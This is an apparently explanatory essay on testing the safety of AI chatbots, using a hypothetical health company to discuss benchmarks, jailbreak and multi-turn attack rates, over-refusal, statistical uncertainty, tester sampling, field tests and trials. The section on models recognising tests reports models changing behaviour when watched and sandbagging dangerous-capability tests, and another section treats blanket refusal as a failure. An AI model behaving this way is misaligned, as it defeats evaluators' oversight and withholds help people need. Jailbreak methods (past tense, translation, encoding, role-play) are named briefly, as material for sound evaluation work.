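A benchmark is saturated when nearly every system scores so well that the results no longer distinguish between them. The sign is that systems with similarly excellent scores get different scores on a harder test. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" on AILuminate in standard use, but every model tested was less safe when the prompts included jailbreaks. MLCommons is developing a separate jailbreak benchmark that measures how far a system's results fall under attack. Developers replace their own tests for similar reasons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes new, harder tests of the model's safeguards.

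Replacing the questions breaks the comparison with earlier versions of the system, so a company should run the old and new tests side by side for a while. The old test is still worth keeping to detect new faults, such as when a chatbot that used to pass 498 of 500 messages passes only 470.

If test questions leak into a model's training data, the model may do well because it has seen them before. When MLCommons launched AILuminate, none of the models it tested had advance knowledge of the prompts, according to KMWorld's *MLCommons introduces AILuminate an important benchmark to measure the safety of LLMs*. The division into public and private prompts can also help detect leakage later. If the two halves are equally difficult, a model that does much better on the public half has probably trained on it.

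Private prompts are a partial defence. Developers can still train on 12,000 similar ones, and a company receives a copy of the private prompts whenever a tester sends them to a model on its servers. Independent bodies could hold collections under controlled access, as Kaur suggests, but they would still need to replace the prompts from time to time.

Another check is to reword the test prompts, because a model can learn to refuse one phrasing of a request without becoming safer in general. Kaur cites published attacks that succeed by putting the request in the past tense, translating it, encoding it or turning it into role-play. The health company could use more ordinary variations. A nurse could rewrite each message as a hurried text full of typing errors, as a daughter's question about her father, and in Spanish. If the chatbot passes the original but fails the rewritten versions, the original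 result overstates how well it recognizes the symptom.

### Refusals counted as safety

Many benchmarks give credit whenever a chatbot refuses. A chatbot that refused all 12,000 of AILuminate's prompts would be useless, but it would presumably be rated "Excellent", because refusals contain little that could violate the standard.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations*, published on 13 November 2026, criticises this practice. It defines a safety test as one that measures whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe the harm would be. By that definition, a refusal can be the wrong answer. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company on conversations about suicide: "When a user is in crisis, simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure." A model that refused every such question could score perfectly on a test of refusals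 without ever directing anyone to human help.

The paper recommends measuring both compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. In cybersecurity, for example, a model should withhold instructions for an attack but still explain how an organisation can defend itself, as Business Standard reports. Some benchmarks already test for excessive caution. One, XSTest, includes 250 safe prompts that a model should answer.

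The health company's wide definition of harm deals with part of the problem. If a patient describes crushing chest pain and the chatbot replies only that it can't discuss medical matters, the nurses count this as a failure because the reply left out the warning. But the test also needs messages such as "how much paracetamol can I take with a cold?", where the patient deserves a plain answer. Without them, the engineers could improve the score by making the chatbot refuse anything that mentions a drug.

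### One question or a whole conversation

A small test by NPR's reporters shows what a benchmark can miss by asking a single question. Writing as three different voters, the reporters asked five chatbots which candidates to vote for in New York. All five declined, and a single-question benchmark would have recorded only those refusals. The reporters then said they were in a hurry and wanted a quick list, and within two or three prompts every chatbot except Gemini supplied one.

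Cisco compared the two kinds of test on a larger scale, with 15 commercial models, about 30,000 single prompts, and nearly 7,000 attacks spread over more than 1,400 longer conversations. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports these attack success rates:

| Model | Single prompts | Longer conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Low single digits | Nearly 25% |
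| Gemini 3 Pro | About 18% | 73% |
| Claude models | Low single digits | 11% to 16% |
| Nova 2 Lite | Relatively high | About 8% |

These models are no longer the newest, but the lesson about testing still applies. Part of the increase may come from having more tries. GPT-5.4's rate rose about ninefold, so it started near 2.8%. If each conversation gave the attacker five independent tries, repetition alone would raise that to about 13%, which would account for nearly half of the increase. The rest would have to come from other differences, such as attackers adapting to the answers. Repetition can't explain the result for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest rate of the 15 models in longer conversations despite doing relatively badly on single prompts. The ranking changed with the type of test, and for more than half of the models the two rates differed by at least 15 percentage points.

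Anthropic advises judging the whole conversation and failing the model if it responds inappropriately at any point. Its example is a user who asks for help finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each of the user's questions may look innocent, but together they can reveal a romance scam aimed at vulnerable people.

Longer conversations are difficult to fit into a fixed test. If the chatbot asks how long the arm has been numb, a follow-up written in advance may not answer the question. Anthropic therefore uses a second model to play the user and respond to the first one's replies. This is more realistic but less repeatable, because two versions of a chatbot no longer receive the same messages. The company would have to run each case several times and keep the conversations to similar lengths, since a longer one offers more chances to fail. It would also need to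 check that the simulated patients write like real ones. A reasonable compromise is to use the single messages weekly and simulate conversations before a release.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* listed among its limitations the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reported that the company's models had recognised tests in some scenarios and changed their behaviour. They could also deliberately underperform, or "sandbag", on a test of dangerous abilities.

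In one OpenAI study, models that often engaged in "metagaming", or reasoning about the test itself, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. OpenAI thinks the model's idea of the test's purpose may help explain this. Perhaps a model treats a warning in an artificial setting as an obstacle it is supposed to get around. Assessors therefore can't correct for models recognising tests by assuming that they always behave worse in real use. The test was still useful for comparing models, since those that did better on it also tended to do better in real use.

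The most direct way to detect whether a model behaves differently in tests is to compare similar cases from testing and real use. Developers also try to make tests harder to recognise. Anthropic builds some scenarios from real internal transcripts, and OpenAI has models continue real conversations with identifying details removed. But inconsistencies in a simulated tool's replies can still reveal that the scenario is a test, and OpenAI warns that a setting that looked realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

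A health test made up of 500 well-punctuated messages, each with one textbook symptom, is easy to recognise as a test. Real patients often ramble, misspell the names of their tablets and mention the important thing last. Test messages with these features are harder to recognise, and they would be worth writing even if they weren't, because they are closer to real use.

### What NIST's guidance would repair

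In February 2026 NIST published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3). According to Jamison (2026), in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, AI 800-3 responds to evaluators who leave their assumptions unstated, confuse different measures of performance or don't account well enough for uncertainty. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, performance on the fixed questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, performance on the wider population of similar questions. The two can differ, and evaluators have to calculate them differently.

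In the cheating test, which has 25 scenarios, a model could score about 4% by cheating every time in one scenario and never in the others. If a tester ran each scenario 40 times, such a model would cheat in 40 of the 1,000 runs. Treating the runs as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 5%. But the runs cover only 25 scenarios, and one failure in 25 gives an interval of about 0.1% to 20% for all similar scenarios. The tester would need more scenarios to narrow that interval, because repeating the same 25 would hardly change it.

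NIST highlights generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the system's tendency to fail and the difficulty of the questions together. In a simple version, if *r* is the probability that a system fails a particular question,

log(*r* / (1 − *r*)) = *a* + *b*.

Here *a* is the system's general tendency to fail, and *b* is how much harder or easier this question is than a typical one. The method treats the values of *b* as random draws from a wider population and estimates how much they vary. If they vary greatly, the result depends heavily on which questions the testers chose and is therefore more uncertain. The estimates also show which questions are unusually hard. The method is more precise than simpler ones only if its assumptions fit the data, which is hard to check with only 25 scenarios.

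This would correct the common mistake of reporting a score on a few hundred prompts as if it applied to every prompt of that kind. It would not address leakage, credit for refusals or models that recognise a test. It also would not make the questions resemble real use, because the wider population consists of questions similar to those in the test. If the health company's 500 messages are all in tidy English, even a perfect estimate of generalized accuracy will only show how well the chatbot handles tidy English.

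A companion document, AI 800-2, covers how evaluators design, carry out and use automated benchmarks of language models. NIST released it as a draft for public comment.

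## Choosing people who represent the users

The health company could ask 1,000 people to use its chatbot for realistic problems and count how often they make a dangerous decision. The result would depend on which 1,000 people it chose. A sample is representative only of a particular population, but Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that practitioners often wrote red-teaming prompts without a target population, so they rarely considered whom the results would apply to.

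### Representative of whom?

The company can choose among at least four populations: all adults, all its users, all its conversations, and the people its mistakes are most likely to hurt.

Suppose that 500,000 people hold the week's million conversations. Of these, 450,000 hold one each and the other 50,000 hold 11 each. The heavy users are a tenth of all users but supply 55% of the conversations. Suppose also that 900 of the 1,000 harmful conversations involve light users, perhaps because they don't know which details to mention. The harm rate then depends on how the company draws its sample:

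| What the company draws at random | Share from heavy users | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 55% | 0.10% |
| Users, then one conversation from each | 10% | 0.18% |

The first rate predicts how many harmful conversations to expect next week, while the second describes the risk to a typical user. A sample of all adults would give a different rate, since most of them have never used the chatbot. That sample would suit a government that wanted to know how the public would fare if a national health service adopted the chatbot.

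Some people also use AI far more than others. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, studied people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. Most used it on only a few days, and a small number used it on many. To get enough heavy users, the researchers sampled about 250 people for each number of active days from 1 to 49, and about 250 more who had been active for longer. From the start, heavy users wrote more complex messages and did more programming and professional writing. The differences between heavy and light users were about ten times larger than the changes in any one person's habits, so the health company can't assume that light users will start to behave like heavy ones with practice.

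Risk estimates can differ greatly depending on whether they count conversations or users. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026), an AI judge rated about one in five real health conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan as high-risk, but 51.6% to 61.7% of users, depending on the country, had received at least one high-risk answer. The users were paid volunteers, so neither figure necessarily holds for everyone who asks ChatGPT about their health.

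The person at risk may not be the user. Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026), in *How people use Copilot for Health*, analysed more than 500,000 conversations and found that one in seven of those about symptoms or conditions concerned someone else, such as a child or an ageing parent. Even a perfect sample of users would miss a father whose daughter describes his sudden confusion to the system. Some of the test tasks should therefore involve asking on another person's behalf.

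The setting can be unrepresentative too. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that questions about symptoms and emotional health became more common in the evening and at night, and that people asked more personal health questions on phones than on computers. Even if the company recruited representative users, testing them on laptops in its office in the morning could produce conversations that differ from those in ordinary use.

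### Four ways to find people

A sampling frame is the list from which a researcher draws a sample. If the draw is random, everybody on the list has a known chance of selection, and the researcher can calculate how far off the result is likely to be by chance. The health company's list of accounts is already a good frame for its users, but it leaves out people who use the chatbot without an account and counts some people twice. Many of those invited will also decline.

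There is no comparable list of adults who use chatbots, so researchers have to start with the whole population. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, did this for a survey in February 2026, and *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) explains the method. Pew recruits people to a standing panel by posting letters to random households from the US Postal Service's address file, which covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. In each household, it invites the adult with the next birthday. For this survey it sampled 5,854 panel members, of whom 5,119 responded, 189 by telephone and the rest online. The margin of sampling error was 1.6 percentage points.

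That is a response rate of 87%, but it leaves out everyone lost at earlier stages. Only 12% of households had responded to the recruitment surveys, 74% of the people then invited had joined the panel, and 40% of those were still active. Multiplying the four rates gives a cumulative response rate of about 3%. The margin of error accounts only for chance, not for any differences between the people who responded and the missing 97%.

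Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* measures how much this matters by comparing survey results with government data. The 2021 test covered three panels recruited at random and three samples of online volunteers, with about 5,000 people in each. Across 28 measures, such as voting and health, the average error was 2.6 percentage points for the random panels and 5.8 for the volunteers, after the same weighting. For adults under 30, the errors were 3.6 and 11.2 points. The random panels were evidently still fairly accurate despite a low response rate, but they overstated turnout in the 2020 election by eight or nine points because people who join panels are unusually engaged in politics. Panel members may also be unusually careful about medical advice.

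Even a large survey includes few people who use chatbots for sensitive purposes. The percentages below come from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), and the last column shows roughly how many of the 5,119 respondents each percentage represents.

| Use of chatbots | Share of adults | Approximate respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Any use | 49% | 2,600 |
| Medical advice | 20% | 1,000 |
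| Emotional support or advice | 10% | 500 |
| Companionship | 4% | 200 |

If chatbots seriously harmed 1% of the people who use them for companionship, the survey would include about two of those harmed. The survey also includes few older users, since only 23% of adults aged 65 or over use a chatbot, which is about 300 of the respondents.

Quota samples are cheaper. The researcher recruits volunteers from an opt-in panel, whose members have signed up through advertisements or reward sites, until there are enough women over 65, enough men without a degree and so on. The sample then matches the population on those features, but nobody chose its members at random, so the results hold for other people only if volunteers behave like non-volunteers of the same age, sex and education. According to *The Accuracy of Measurements*, a task force of the American pollsters' association concluded in 2013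 that such samples had often done well in election polling but that the evidence was less clear elsewhere. Election pollsters can check their methods against the official count, while a health company usually has no comparable figure to check against.

Opt-in panels also attract people who will give any answer to collect the reward. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) describes a survey of 11,114 people that included four trap questions. One was about a social network that doesn't exist, and another was whether the respondent had ever visited the International Space Station. Ten per cent said they had been to the space station, and 18% failed at least one trap question.

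False answers like these can outnumber true reports of a rare harm. In the same survey, 7% of people answered "yes" to at least 10 of 15 ordinary yes/no questions. Suppose the health company asked such a panel whether a chatbot had ever delayed their care, and it had for 1% of them. If another 7% said "yes" to everything, the company would measure about 8%.

Most of these people failed at least one trap question, and removing everyone who did cut the 7% to 1%. Keeping only people whose names and addresses matched voter records instead raised the figure to 12%, because many genuine respondents had declined to give their details and some bogus ones gave details that matched. A field test is easier to check than a poll because the company can read what each tester typed. But a tester could have a second chatbot write the messages, and Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten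 polling’s future?* warns that some people already use AI to fake survey responses at scale.

The last way to find people is an open call, such as a public contest or a notice on the company's website. It can attract many people quickly, but nobody knows how they differ from those who ignored it. The four methods support different conclusions:

| Method | Who has a chance of selection | What the results can show |
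|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the company's accounts | Every account holder | Rates among account holders, with a margin of error |
| Probability-based panel | Nearly every adult with a postal address | Rates among adults, or among chatbot users in general |
| Quotas from an opt-in panel | Panel members who accept | Rates, if volunteers behave like similar people outside the panel |
| Open call | Anyone who hears of it and is interested | That a failure exists, but not its rate |

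### Weighting, and what it costs

The company can weight people much as it weighted its test messages, counting members of an overrepresented group for less and everybody else for more. Suppose it recruits 1,000 testers, of whom 80% are under 35, and finds that wrong decisions follow in 2% of the younger testers' cases and 10% of the older ones'. Among its users, only 40% are under 35. The weight for each group is its share of the users divided by its share of the testers:

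| Age | Testers | Share of users | Weight | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 800 | 40% | 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 | 2% |
| 35 and over | 200 | 60% | 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 | 10% |

If each tester handles one case, younger testers make 16 wrong decisions and older testers make 20, for a raw error rate of 3.6%. The weighted rate is 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 10% = 6.8%, nearly twice the raw rate.

The price is precision, because the estimate now depends heavily on 200 people. The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the weighted sample. With *w* for each person's weight, the usual approximation is

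*n*_eff = (Σ *w*)² / Σ *w*².

The weights add up to 800 × 0.5 + 200 × 3 = 1,000, and their squares to 800 × 0.25 + 200 × 9 = 2,000. The effective sample size is therefore 1,000² / 2,000 = 500, so weighting halves the company's effective sample. This formula applies when results vary equally in both groups. In this example they vary more among older testers, and an exact calculation gives about 380.

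Weighting also makes Pew's estimates less precise. A simple random sample of 5,119 people would have a margin of error of about 1.4 points, so Pew's margin of 1.6 implies an effective sample of roughly 3,750. Gottfried and colleagues also report that the 127 respondents who had heard nothing about AI had an effective sample size of 97. To limit this loss, Pew trims the most extreme weights, which makes the estimates steadier but the match to the population slightly less exact.

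Some real samples are as young as the one in the example. *Public attitudes and practices toward using AI chatbots for healthcare assistance* surveyed people in several countries, and 89% of the 2,461 who had used chatbots for healthcare were under 35. Use was only weakly related to age in that survey, which suggests that most respondents were young, whether or not they used chatbots. The 89% figure therefore doesn't show that older people rarely use chatbots for healthcare.

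The weights depend on accurate figures for the user population, which can change quickly. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that, among users whose names could be classified, the share with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025. A test weighted to match the users of January 2024 would no longer have represented the users of July 2025. The health company should use figures for its users' ages and languages from the same month as the test.

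### What weighting cannot repair

Weighting corrects for differences that the researcher has measured. Older people who volunteer to test a chatbot are probably more confident using one than most people their age, since Gottfried and colleagues found that only 6% of adults aged 65 or over were extremely or very confident in using chatbots. Suppose all 200 of the company's older testers are confident and make wrong decisions in 10% of cases. If half of its older users are not confident and make wrong decisions in 20% of cases, the rate for older users is 15% and the overall rate is 9.8%. The company would still report 6.8% and could not detect the error from its data.

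The health company could also ask testers how confident they are and weight for that, but it would need the same information about its users, and it would still miss any difference it hadn't thought to ask about. The New York University researchers who proposed data donation in Tech Policy Press acknowledge the same problem with people who agree to share their chats. From their experience with social media data, they recommend making it easier to take part, since every extra step changes who remains in the sample. The company could, for example, let people test the chatbot on their own phones without installing anything.

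Weighting can't correct for a group that is missing from the sample altogether. If none of the 1,000 testers writes in Spanish, there are no results from Spanish-language testers to weight more heavily. Pew's survey covers only adults living outside institutions, so it doesn't represent people in nursing homes. Pew interviews in English and Spanish, and warns that its results for Asian Americans represent only those who speak English.

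Weighting can make matters worse if some members of a small group are impostors. Mercer found that people who described themselves as Hispanic were 22 percentage points more likely to fail a trap question than those who described themselves as White, probably because many bogus respondents falsely claimed to be Hispanic. If a sample has too few Hispanic members, weighting gives each impostor among them extra influence.

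### When to include more of a vulnerable group

Oversampling means recruiting more of a group than its share of the population. Pew invited every Asian member of its panel to the February survey. 554 responded, and Pew then weighted their answers to match the group's true share of the population. Oversampling makes sense when a group would otherwise be too small to study, or when it suffers much of the harm.

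Spanish speakers meet both conditions at the health company, since they account for 5% of the conversations but 60% of the harmful ones. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain about 500 in Spanish, about six of them harmful. If the company drew 2,000 in Spanish and 8,000 in other languages, it could expect 24 harmful ones in Spanish, enough to begin to see what they have in common. After weighting, its estimate of the overall harm rate would also be about as precise as one from a random sample of 16,000. That gain depends on the harm being concentrated among Spanish speakers, and if it were spread evenly, oversampling them would make the overall estimate less precise.

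Including people who speak languages other than English takes more than translating the questionnaire. About 45% of the Copilot health conversations were in English, but Majumdar and colleagues note that most AI testing covers English only. The company could recruit Spanish speakers through community clinics, with invitations in Spanish, since people who don't trust the company may trust a nurse they know. However, patients of one clinic are still a convenience sample.

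Surveys of adults leave out minors, who also use chatbots for sensitive purposes. Pew Research Center's *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* reports that 12% of American teenagers have gotten emotional support from a chatbot. Use also varies with age among minors. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* reports that the odds of having asked a chatbot for mental health advice were nearly three times as high at ages 15 to 17 as at 12 to 14, after adjustment for other differences.

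A test with minors should have approval from an ethics committee, a parent's permission and the young person's own agreement. But requiring a parent's permission will exclude many young people who turn to a chatbot because they don't want their parents to know. The company could partly make up for this by asking 18- and 19-year-olds to write the messages they would have sent at 15, and having staff send them. This would test the chatbot's answers, but not what a 15-year-old would do with them.

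It would be unethical to recruit people in crisis to test an unproven chatbot. Crisis-line staff can play the part instead, as can people who have recovered from a crisis and feel able to revisit it. They should be free to stop at any time without losing their pay. A clinician should be on call, including during tests with the general public, since some of those testers may need help. Role-play can show whether the chatbot recognises a crisis and responds well, but not how often real users are in crisis.

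### Skilled testers or a cross-section

Testing with a cross-section of users is an inefficient way to find rare failures. If 1,000 ordinary testers each have one conversation with a chatbot, there is about a 10% chance that any of them will encounter a failure that occurs in one conversation in 10,000. But a pharmacist who suspects that the chatbot confuses two drugs can check in a few minutes.

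Ordinary testers may also not notice when something has gone wrong. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, surveyed 960 Americans and found that they were widely aware of failures visible in a chatbot's output, such as invented facts, but often unaware of problems with how developers collect and use data. Bad medical advice, such as a suggestion to stretch a numb arm, can be just as hard to notice.

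People from the groups most at risk know things that doctors and the average user miss. But a cross-section of 1,000 users would include only about 50 Spanish speakers, so their experience would barely affect the overall average.

But skilled testers are poor stand-ins for patients. A doctor who plays a patient is likely to mention the symptom that matters, how long it has lasted and what medicines the patient takes, because doctors know these details matter. Real patients often leave them out, so testing with experts can make a chatbot look safer than it is, not only more dangerous. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) similarly notes that language models now achieve nearly perfect scores on exams, but that these scores do not necessarily carry over to real use.

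The advocates of skilled and affected testers are right about how to find out whether a failure exists and what causes it. The company needs a representative sample to estimate how often users encounter that failure. People at risk also have the strongest claim to say which failures are intolerable, and averaging over all users can't settle that question.

Representative testers are harder to find for security tests. CSET points out that testers can fail to represent highly skilled malicious actors, not only ordinary users. There is no list of attackers to sample at random, so nobody can estimate how often attackers in general would succeed. A company can only report what testers with a stated level of skill achieved in a stated time.

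The health company's patients are much easier to sample, and the company can use both kinds of tester in turn. If its emergency doctors discover that the chatbot misses a stroke when the patient blames the symptoms on a bad night's sleep, the company can ask a random sample of its users to describe the same symptoms in their own words, then count how many mention sleep.

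## Testing with people: field tests and randomised trials

By asking users to describe a possible stroke in their own words, the health company learns the kind of messages its chatbot has to handle, but not what people do after reading the answers. *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) describes a system's output as only the first step in a chain. Someone also has to see the output, make sense of it and act on it, and the action has to have some effect. Red teams and benchmarks mostly examine only the output, while field tests follow ordinary people through the next step or two. Randomised trials, which assign people to different tools by chance, can show whether people would have done better without the chatbot.

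### Running a field test

NIST's ARIA pilot is a useful case because NIST published its instructions and questionnaires along with the results. Five organisations submitted seven applications (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*). The pilot had three scenarios. In TV Spoilers, the application had to discuss a series without giving away the plot. In Meal Planner, it had to respect the user's diet, and in Pathfinder, give accurate travel information.

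*The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) explains that these harmless subjects stand in for more serious ones. A spoiler, for example, represents private or dangerous information that a system should withhold. The substitution makes the test safe and repeatable, but somebody still has to show that a system that withholds spoilers will also withhold medical records.

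Every application went through model testing (scripted prompts), red teaming and field testing. For Meal Planner, NIST (2025) told red teamers to obtain recipes containing allergens or other forbidden ingredients. It asked field testers to imagine planning a meal around their own restrictions or preferences, and to keep messaging until they felt they had the information they needed. Before each scenario, field testers got some practice in a "free play" session on a topic of their choice.

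Neutral instructions are hard to write. NIST planned not to tell testers which application they were using, and its *ARIA Field Tester Orientation* slides asked them to behave as they normally would. But the slides also said that the TV scenario would evaluate whether testers thought they had seen a spoiler. Testers who read that will probably watch for spoilers more closely than ordinary viewers would. The health company should tell its testers only that it is studying how people use the app, and explain the rest afterwards.

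The task also has to make testers work out what to tell the chatbot. If the instructions list a numb arm, slurred speech and a drooping mouth, many testers will copy the list into the chatbot, and the company will learn only how well it responds to ready-made lists. If testers instead watched a short film of somebody with these symptoms, they would have to describe them in their own words. They could then use the app until they had decided whether to wait, phone a doctor or call an ambulance.

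The company should record every message, the version of the chatbot, and each tester's age, language and experience with AI. After each task, NIST's field testers rated the information on seven-point scales, such as one from "inaccurate" to "accurate". They also said whether the application had given them anything that conflicted with their diet, and how likely they were to cook the meal.

Annotators then read and label the dialogues, and comparing their labels with the testers' answers may be the most useful part of the exercise. Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024), in *Draft NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*, use the term "exposure-perception gap" for the difference between what people saw and what they thought they saw. Suppose the nurses find dangerous advice in 12 of 100 dialogues, but only three of those 12 testers noticed a problem. The other nine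 cases are the most worrying, because those testers had no reason to ask anybody else.

In the ARIA pilot, seven annotators made 1,582 annotations on 508 dialogues. In one set of 741 judgements on whether an application had broken its scenario's rules, they answered "unable to determine" 111 times, or 15%, even though the dialogues covered simple subjects such as recipes and television. After testing, NIST matched the questionnaire items and annotation labels to the quality it wanted to measure. In future, it intends to do this at the design stage. The health company should also do this at the design stage, or it may find out only after testing that its nurses and testers have answered different questions.

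### Three kinds of test, three orders of risk

NIST converted the annotators' labels and the testers' answers to a scale from 0 to 10, on which a higher score means more risk. It published example scores for three of the applications:

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

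NIST warns against comparing the applications, since each had a different task. But the kind of test that produced the worst score differed from one application to the next. An evaluator who ran only the scripted prompts would have worried about Meal Planner and might have approved the TV application, whose worst score came in testing with ordinary users.

Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, offer three possible explanations for the Meal Planner result. Users may have missed faults that annotators spotted, the application may have handled automated prompts badly, or the prompts may not have resembled real requests. The third is easy to believe because seven of the eight prompts were about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, including one that asked for them "the more raw, the better".

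Only the detailed scores explain the TV result. The field-testing score of 4.29 is the average of 3.58 from the annotators and 5.00 from the testers. The testers' typical ratings for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction were all 5.00, the middle of the scale. The score for whether the application had revealed spoilers was 0.0, the lowest possible. The application's highest "risk" score therefore came largely from testers' middling ratings rather than from spoilers, the harm the scenario was supposed to represent. Annotators did record some violations in these dialogues, but NIST's rules also count withholding information that the application should give as a violation.

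Based on the annotators' labels alone, red teaming scores slightly higher than field testing for all three applications (3.52 against 3.06, 3.75 against 3.58, and 3.74 against 3.56). So part of the disagreement between the two comes from what NIST asked the testers and how it combined the answers. Each application's overall score is the highest of its three scores, so a handful of scripted prompts determined Meal Planner's.

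The pilot was also very small. Greenberg and colleagues report that the testers' answers behind these scores came from 19 field testers and 51 red teamers, and the annotations from 196 sessions. NIST handled the recruitment itself. The open call that Kennedy and colleagues describe was for red teamers, so it does not show who the field testers were. Nineteen people are too few to represent American adults, however they are chosen or weighted. Even if none of the 19 had met a harmful answer, the true share of people who would meet one could still have been as high as about 15%.

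Greenberg and colleagues do not rank the models, because the scores do not yet account for uncertainty. The pilot mainly showed that an evaluator can run all three kinds of test on the same applications and score the dialogues by a common method. NIST expected thousands of field testers once the programme was fully running. In September 2026, it published a manual for planning such evaluations.

### What a workshop does to a conversation

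A field test can be large and still not measure ordinary use. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* (Sharma, Khadka and colleagues, 2026) reports on a study in Nepal in which 9,035 participants asked GPT-3.5 about these topics between October 2023 and February 2024. The participants came from 45 municipalities and all seven provinces. Four specialists labelled the answers to about 14,000 questions. Only 35.1% of the answers were accurate, complete and free of other faults, but very few were unsafe. The discussion gives the unsafe share as 0.32%, which would be about 45 answers, while the results table lists 98, or 0.74%.

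Even the higher figure is low, probably in part because of the setting. Trained staff recruited people at schools, mothers' groups and meetings of community health volunteers, then held workshops where they explained the project and helped people use the chatbot for about half an hour. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that users may have picked up topics from the staff, looked at one another's screens, or held back real questions because they doubted that the chats were anonymous.

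This matters especially for the unsafe answers. The specialists marked an answer unsafe if it failed to deal properly with life-threatening violence, abuse or mental health problems, and sexual violence was the subject that users raised least. A teenager sitting between classmates is unlikely to ask about abuse. In the notation used for the harm rate, the workshop changed *p(x)*, the share of conversations about each type of situation, and probably reduced the share about the most dangerous ones.

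The set-up affected other results too. A length limit cut off 65% of the answers mid-sentence, which must account for some of the 74% that the specialists marked as inadequate. The analysis also kept only conversations with more than one exchange, so it would have left out anyone who asked only one urgent question.

Nobody dropped out of the workshops, partly because staff could help anyone who struggled with the technology, and the workshops reached many people who would never have answered an online advertisement. When the researchers tried out their methods in two schools in Kathmandu, they considered letting people send messages privately after going home. The health company could combine the two approaches by teaching people to use the app in a group, then letting them use it alone for a week.

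### Why a trial needs a comparison group

A field test without a comparison group can't show whether the chatbot helps or harms. Suppose the company shows 1,000 users a case that needs urgent care, and after consulting the chatbot, 110 of them (11%) decide to wait. If 150 of another 1,000 people decide to wait after consulting whatever they would normally use, the chatbot has reduced the error rate by four percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 7. If only 60 of the second group decide to wait, the same 11% is evidence that the chatbot does harm.

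The company can't just compare its users with people who don't use the chatbot, because non-users may be older, calmer or more likely to have a nurse in the family. Assigning people to the groups at random makes the groups similar on average, even in ways nobody has thought to measure. To keep them similar, the company has to count everyone in their assigned group. If it drops the testers who found the chatbot confusing and switched to a search engine, it will be left with the people the chatbot suited.

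The company also has to decide what the comparison group may use. Banning web searches would make the chatbot look better than it is, since most people with a numb arm and a phone would use the phone to look for advice. But search engines now often show answers written by AI, so the trial may end up comparing one chatbot with another. The company should therefore record what the comparison group consulted.

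Trials of this kind don't estimate prevalence. Only 0.1% of the company's conversations are harmful, so 1,000 testers with everyday questions would produce about one harmful conversation. Giving every tester an urgent case solves that problem, but the trial then measures only the chance of a wrong decision in an urgent case. To turn that into a harm rate for ordinary use, the company must also know how often urgent cases arise.

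### Chatbots as medical assistants for the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues report a trial with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom. They gave participants descriptions of medical situations from a set of ten and asked them to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and to choose a level of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that could use any source.

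The researchers also gave the same cases directly to the models:

| Who handled the cases | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The participants with chatbots did no better than the control group on either measure. The models evidently had the medical knowledge to name the conditions, but much of it did not reach the participants' final answers. Participants left out important details, as patients do, and could not tell the chatbots' good suggestions from the bad ones. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

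A test of answers alone could not have measured this loss. The doctors who judged answers for Draelos and colleagues could identify unsafe advice, but no patients took part, so the study could not show whether people would misread a safe answer or ignore a dangerous one. The health company's nurses have the same limitation because they see only the transcript.

The trial's participants were acting, which could have affected the results in either direction. Somebody with real chest pain can describe it better than somebody who has read about it, but may also be too frightened to type much. Another limitation is that all three models date from 2024 and have long been out of date. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but a lack of knowledge was not the main obstacle to naming the conditions. A chatbot that asks good questions before it gives advice might help more. Fraile Navarro and colleagues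 tested newer models in their triage study, but they wrote the patients' messages themselves, so the study cannot show whether real people now fare better. That would take a new trial with current models, the same cases and a new control group.

### Simulated users

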